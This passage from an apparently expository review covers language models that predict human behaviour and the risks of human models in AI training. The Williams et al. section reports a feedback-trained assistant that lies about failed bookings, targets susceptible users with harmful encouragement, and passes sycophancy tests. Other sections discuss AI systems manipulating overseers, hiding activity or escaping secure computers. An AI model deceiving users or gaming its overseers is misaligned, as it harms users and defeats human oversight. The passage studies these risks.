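Oh and Gobet's central finding concerns model size. Eight of their models had the same training set-up and could read equally long transcripts. On new participants in the Psych-101 experiments, these models' NLLs ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537, a span of 0.028 nats. On eighteen experiments outside Psych-101, they ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, a span of 0.244 nats. The typical probability they gave to a person's real choice was therefore 58–60% on familiar experiments and 36–45% on unseen ones.

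In the familiar experiments, fine-tuning lowered the NLL by 0.188 on average, about ten times as much as going from the smallest to the largest model in a family, which lowered it by about 0.02. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur with larger adapters. The next table shows how much a tenfold increase in size improved prediction before and after fine-tuning.

| Gain from a model ten times larger (nats) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
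|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, familiar experiments | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3, unseen experiments | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3, familiar experiments | 0.177 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3, unseen experiments | 0.204 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning can teach a small model the experiments in the training data, which removes most of a large model's advantage on them, but it doesn't give the small model whatever helps a large model with experiments outside that data. Binz and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in Minitaur, an 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur, which performed well on experiments close to its training data but was less reliable on others.

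All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best untuned one, Qwen3-14B, on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on unseen ones. Four of the fourteen could process only part of the longer transcripts, but that could explain at most four of the eleven failures. For a new kind of judgement, a developer might therefore do better with a strong untuned model than with a small one fine-tuned on millions of human choices.

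A developer would not discover this by testing on held-out participants, because all eight comparable models score almost the same on that test. Reward models have the same problem when developers check them only against comparisons like those in their training data.

More data from the same experiments would help little. Each time Oh and Gobet doubled the number of participants, the gain shrank, and the last doubling improved their largest model by only 0.008 nats. They included all 160 experiments in every version of the training data, so they did not measure the effect of a wider variety of experiments, but they suspect it would help more than adding participants.

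### Post-training and human-likeness

The assistants developers use as judges and simulated users have usually been post-trained. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how post-training affects models' predictions of people. They assembled Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. It covers more kinds of experiment than its predecessor, Psych-101, and includes details such as participants' age, nationality and questionnaire answers. They then compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions of the same models.

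The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The average difference from the base model, measured as Cohen's $d$, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for those trained to reason, and 0.07 for those trained to process images. Cohen's $d$ divides a difference by the spread of the data, and 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect.

The gap has grown with newer models. In instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, a family of open models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same generations, so the growing gap comes from post-training.

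After post-training, the models' single most likely answer matched people's answers less often than before. Their lower scores on varied human behaviour therefore can't be explained only by their answers becoming more predictable, which would lower the scores even if the most likely answer still matched what most people do. The gap between base and post-trained models was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. The researchers suggest that reasoning training, which rewards correct answers, overwrites the rules of thumb and biases that a base model learns from human text.

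Personal details did not help predict a person's choices either. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results where available. The effect on prediction ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, and it stayed negligible in studies of child development, where age is known to affect behaviour. Such descriptions, which developers also give to simulated users, may still make a simulated group more realistic as a whole.

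A model may learn to use such details if it is trained to do so. Oh and Gobet cite Kolluri and colleagues (2025), who trained models on pairs of responses from people with different demographic profiles and predicted individuals more accurately than with ordinary fine-tuning. Neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 tracks the same person across experiments, so a model can't learn from them how someone's behaviour in one task relates to their behaviour in another.

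### Does training on behaviour help with new tasks?

Further training does not always make a model less human-like. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than its base model by 0.28 (standard error 0.10) on Psych-201 tasks it had not been trained on. This seems to conflict with Oh and Gobet's finding that only three of fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best untuned model on unseen experiments.

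The two studies use different baselines. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the Llama model it came from, which measures what the training added. Oh and Gobet compared all fourteen models with one strong competitor, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. Training on human choices can improve a small model and still leave it behind a larger untuned one. Centaur is also much larger than any of the fourteen, and size helped most on unseen experiments.

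The evidence therefore favours starting from a large base model and then training it on behaviour, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. With a standard error of 0.10, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.48. The comparison with Llama also doesn't show whether Centaur would beat a stronger base model such as Qwen2.5-72B, which predicted people best of the models in the post-training study.

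### Using such models as judges or rewards

Whether a judge should resemble people depends on its job. A model that checks proofs should be better than people at finding errors, but a model that predicts which explanation a user will misunderstand has to reproduce the misunderstanding. An assistant trained to give correct answers is less suited to the second job. The same difficulty affects Lang and Forré's proposal to prompt a network to think like a typical evaluator, since an assistant may notice a security flaw that the evaluator would miss.

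The Psych-201 results are only indirect evidence about judges, because the average effects are small and the participants were doing laboratory tasks rather than comparing an assistant's answers. A base model is also harder to use as a judge because it has not learned to follow a rubric. It is reasonable to check a judge against new human verdicts on the material it will score, especially after switching to a newer model, since a more capable assistant may predict people less accurately.

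Binz and colleagues and their critics tested Centaur as a predictor and a simulator, but not as a reward for training an assistant. The nearest experiment that Oh and Gobet describe used people's choices to train a human model, and involved no assistant. In it, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to predict choices between gambles. The model reasoned in writing and then predicted what share of people would choose gamble B. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its prediction and the real share, so predicting 60% when 71% of people chose B earned 0.89.

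A developer could use a model like Centaur as a reward by describing a comparison of two answers as an experiment and using the predicted probability of each choice as its score. This task would be unfamiliar to a model trained mostly on gambles, memory tests and bandit games. Training an assistant on these scores would also push it towards answers with extreme scores. Oh and Gobet note that nobody has tested whether these models extrapolate reliably to conditions that produce more extreme outcomes than any in Psych-101.

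## Whether a fuller model of people makes an AI system more dangerous

An accurate human model can be a hazard, because a system that predicts people well can also predict the people who check its work. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, and calls for more research on building it safely without human models.

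People use procedures to judge what they want, such as approving whatever looks good after a short inspection, and the results can differ from what they would want on reflection. A human model learns these procedures, so even a perfect model would reproduce the mistakes people make when they are hurried or misinformed.

### Losing the independent check

Suppose an AGI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, and its designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust this result more if the system had no model of people, because a system that knows what planners approve of can pass with a design that merely looks good to them.

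Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Planners approve 95% of good designs and mistakenly approve 1% of bad ones. One system understands transport but not planners, and half its designs are good. If its mistakes are unrelated to the planners' blind spots, 99% of the designs they approve are good. Another system knows nothing about transport but predicts the planners perfectly. It searches through random designs, of which one in a thousand is good, until it finds one they will approve. The planners then approve everything it submits, but only 9% of those designs are good, even though the planners are equally careful in both cases. A real system would know something about both transport and planners, and the value of the planners' approval would depend on which knowledge contributed more to its designs.

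Kumar and Garrabrant compare training a system on a model of the people who will check it to preparing for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. The same problem arises with an ordinary reward model. Training an assistant against a model of its raters optimises it for the kind of human judgement that a developer might later use to check it, so new raters with the same partial view will miss the same errors.

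Even without human models, the check isn't fully independent. When planners reject a flawed design, the developers change the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may arrive at a version whose flaws the planners overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure from training, because developers revise a system far less often than a training algorithm does.

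### Bugs, threats and simulated people

The post also considers what happens if the first AGI differs from its design because of programming errors or confused thinking. Some errors are worse in a system that knows a lot about people. A sign error that reverses the goal of a puzzle-solving program leaves the puzzles unsolved, but the same error in a program with an accurate account of human values would make it pursue what people most want to avoid.

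A faulty system can also hide its activity or break out of a secure computer more easily if it can predict which mistakes its supervisors will make. Kumar and Garrabrant think only a small design change separates a system that models people accurately from one that uses the model to manipulate them. If a system reliably protects what people value, an outsider can also try to control it by threatening those things.

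Two other risks apply mainly to detailed models. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be conscious and able to suffer, and training could run it millions of times. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". A system that predicts goal-directed people might also develop parts that pursue goals of their own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly.

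A network that scores Reddit summaries contains little that resembles a person, so the worry about suffering applies mostly to general human models. The post supports caution about very detailed models, but it gives no test for when a simulation matters morally, so a developer can't tell from it how much detail is too much.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim that their arguments are decisive. They conclude that developers should model people either very well or not at all, depending on whether modelling people is a good idea. The partial models developers use now fit neither option well. An assistant trained with them can learn what its raters overlook, but the models are not accurate enough to trust on unfamiliar outputs.

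### What Shah and Garrabrant disagree about

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who led the study of learning people's biases from demonstrations, discussed the argument with Garrabrant in a conversation published in 2021. By then Garrabrant had a reason he considered stronger than those in the post. He said that with perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might learn to look inside a system and tell whether it was reasoning about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system that reasons about people was trying to help them or to manipulate them. Developers might at least be able to check whether a system obeyed a ban on all modelling of people.

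Shah replied that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and much less on where its feedback comes from. A physics system may need to know little about people even if it is trained on human feedback, whereas a sales system needs to know a lot about them wherever its feedback comes from. Garrabrant answered that human overseers judge how a system reasons as well as what it concludes. They can't define good reasoning independently of their own habits, so their feedback inevitably contains information about them. Shah accepted this and guessed, with numbers he said he had made up, that feedback on reasoning might multiply a physics system's information about people by ten but increase a sales system's by only about 1%.

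Human oversight therefore teaches a system about its overseers, but going without it is also dangerous. A system that gets no feedback on its reasoning has to discover by trial and error how to reason, much as evolution did, and may end up thinking in ways that people can't follow. Garrabrant thought the two dangers were different in kind and wanted researchers to work on both, particularly because few were working on AI without human models. Shah expected oversight to be good enough to prevent manipulation.

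Shah had also argued, in an earlier comment on the post, that a system ignorant of people would not know what they want. Suppose a system could behave in about a million ways and people want only one. If each piece of information rules out half of the remaining possibilities, the system needs about 20 pieces to find the right one. A general safety rule, such as avoiding large side effects, supplies only a few. The most useful systems will have nearly all the pieces, so they will understand people well even if no one gave them a human model. Developers could avoid this only by giving up the most useful systems, which Shah thought would require either strong global coordination or a single developer far ahead of the rest.

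Neither Shah nor Garrabrant thought that building powerful AI without human models was likely to succeed. Shah thought that one form of human oversight, in which people break hard problems into parts that an AI learns to solve, was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant did not expect any plan he knew of to work, so an unlikely one still seemed worth exploring. Shah granted that a system without human models might be safer while it was only somewhat more capable than people. He feared it more at much higher levels of capability, because a system with goals of its own could learn about people quickly once that became useful. Their main remaining disagreement is whether overseers can catch manipulation by a system that understands them.

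### When a training model teaches a system about people

The warnings about manipulation concern what the trained system has learned about people, but a human model used in training is usually a separate program. The trained system has no access to that program's internals, and the developer can delete the program once training ends. For example, the simulated robot that learned a backflip from human comparisons was scored by a model of human judgement, but information about people would not have helped it perform the backflip.

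Training encourages a system to use knowledge of people when that knowledge earns reward. This can happen if people react differently to the same output and the system has clues about who is reacting. Suppose 2% of users rate a manipulative reply 1 point higher than an honest one, and the other 98% rate it 1 point lower. An assistant that manipulates everyone loses 0.96 points per user on average, so training discourages it. An assistant that recognises the 2% and manipulates only them gains an average of 0.02 points per user, and the gain stays positive however rare such users are. If the assistant can only guess who they are, manipulating a user still raises its expected reward when that user is more than 50% likely to be one of them.

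A reward model that scores a reply the same way for every user gives an assistant no incentive to tell users apart, though the assistant can still exploit mistakes that most raters make. A general human model that predicts each person's reaction does create that incentive, but it also rewards useful adaptation, such as explaining a diagnosis differently to a nurse and to a frightened patient.

A fuller model of people can also make training safer. If it accounts for what evaluators failed to see, training can stop rewarding the AI system for hiding errors from them. This method uses a person's reaction as evidence of what they want. The danger grows when training treats the reaction itself as the goal, because the system is then rewarded for anything that produces it.

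### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when an assistant is trained to get positive reactions from users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant that Meta had already trained to avoid harm. Language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Over several rounds, the researchers used KTO to train the assistant on these ratings.

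At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour, and the assistant developed harmful habits within a few rounds. It learned to encourage users who wanted approval for drug use, violence or theft. When a ticket booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it claimed the booking had succeeded. It left out the drawbacks when users were undecided about something harmful, and it agreed with extreme political views.

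The researchers then made only some users susceptible in the therapy-like conversations. Each conversation began with a description of the user, who was either gullible and dependent on the chatbot or independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible.

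Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training examples. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

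Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the targeting. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained assistant scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved its scores but did little to reduce the harm, so a developer who relied on these tests might have concluded that the problem was solved.

In this experiment the human model was the set of simulated users, and it could cause harm even if it was accurate. If 2% of real users would reward encouragement to take drugs, a simulator that includes them is more faithful than one that leaves them out, but it trains the assistant to behave worse. The assistant had probably already learned what a dependent person is like from the large amount of human writing it was trained on, rather than from the simulator. The feedback trained it to use that knowledge.

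The study did not compare fuller human models with simpler ones, so it can't show that fuller models cause more harm. All of its users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose the instructions that made them reward bad advice. They describe one of the four settings as unrealistic, but argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people would react similarly.

Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, from the same year, in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about factual and programming questions. Williams and colleagues expect annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the particular annotator and can only use tricks that work on most of them. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is similar but less clear evidence.

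Williams and colleagues found that harm learned in one of their settings often carried over to others. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes other research in which models trained on narrow, unsafe data became harmful or deceptive in other settings. It also notes growing support for training language models with simulated users, which makes the choice of whom to simulate more important.

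### Persuasion by volume

An AI system may be able to influence people strongly without having trained against a detailed human model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuaders including several commercial language models, 56 elite debaters and professional canvassers. People rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of the persuaders, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat on a non-political topic.

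AI moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary online workers. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's.

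The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false.

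In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and one with a canvasser by 7 pence. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

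None of these experiments varied how much information the AI had about its listeners or trained an AI against a human model, so they don't show that a fuller human model makes a system more persuasive. When its speed and length were limited, the AI only matched expert debaters, which suggests that its advantage came from how much it could say rather than from a better model of the listener. Still, existing models already capture enough about people to argue as well as those experts.

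A fast AI system can weaken independent checks by supplying more arguments than people have time to verify, and leaving out the human model would not fully prevent this. The planners in Kumar and Garrabrant's example face this problem because they have to judge a design together with the arguments for it. Developers could limit the length and speed of the arguments a system gives its auditors, but Hackenburg and colleagues studied political opinions and donations, so their results don't show how much this would help people doing technical checks.

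### Keeping AI to technical work

Garrabrant's alternative is to build AI for science and engineering that models people little or not at all. Shah gave AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an example. Garrabrant imagined systems that learn mathematics or physics in simulated environments, much as Go programs learn by playing against themselves. He thought it plausible, though not likely, that such AI could become powerful, that it would be safer, and that its scientific work would be enough to avert catastrophe. Shah was somewhat more doubtful of each claim.

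Kumar and Garrabrant had already described several difficulties with building AI systems without human models. A transit system is for people, so its designer needs to know something about them, and even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who wrote them. People also describe tasks vaguely and leave out much of what they care about. And a system that can manufacture objects atom by atom may still lack the information needed to determine which objects would make anyone's life better.

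Kumar and Garrabrant expected a system trained on human text and video to be much more likely to acquire human models than one trained in a computer-generated world. The leading systems are now trained on human text. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said in a December 2025 talk that this training probably makes human concepts available to structure an AI's preferences and the characters it adopts. AI models already seem able to track human ideas of good and bad, and detailed human personalities. Llama could predict the choices of participants in psychology experiments almost as well as specialised psychological models could, before anyone trained it on those choices.

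The proposal can no longer be applied in its original form to general assistants built in this way, because removing the reward model would not remove what they learned about people from human writing. Developers can still build specialised systems like AlphaFold, and they can keep human judgement out of part of a general assistant's training. If a program checks a proof and supplies the reward, the assistant still knows about people, but that reward does not train it to please them. A mathematician who later reads the proof is then a more independent check than one whose approval the assistant was trained to win. This only works where a program can check the answer, and the assistant may still learn to exploit faults in the program.

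Knowledge of people may also improve safety. Carlsmith suggests that it could make it easier to get an AI to behave decently, although an AI with a human-like character might react badly to its strange position and to restrictions that would be wrong to place on a person. An AI that had never learned from people would avoid that problem, but people might find its reasoning much harder to understand. Garrabrant saw this danger in letting a system discover for itself how to think.
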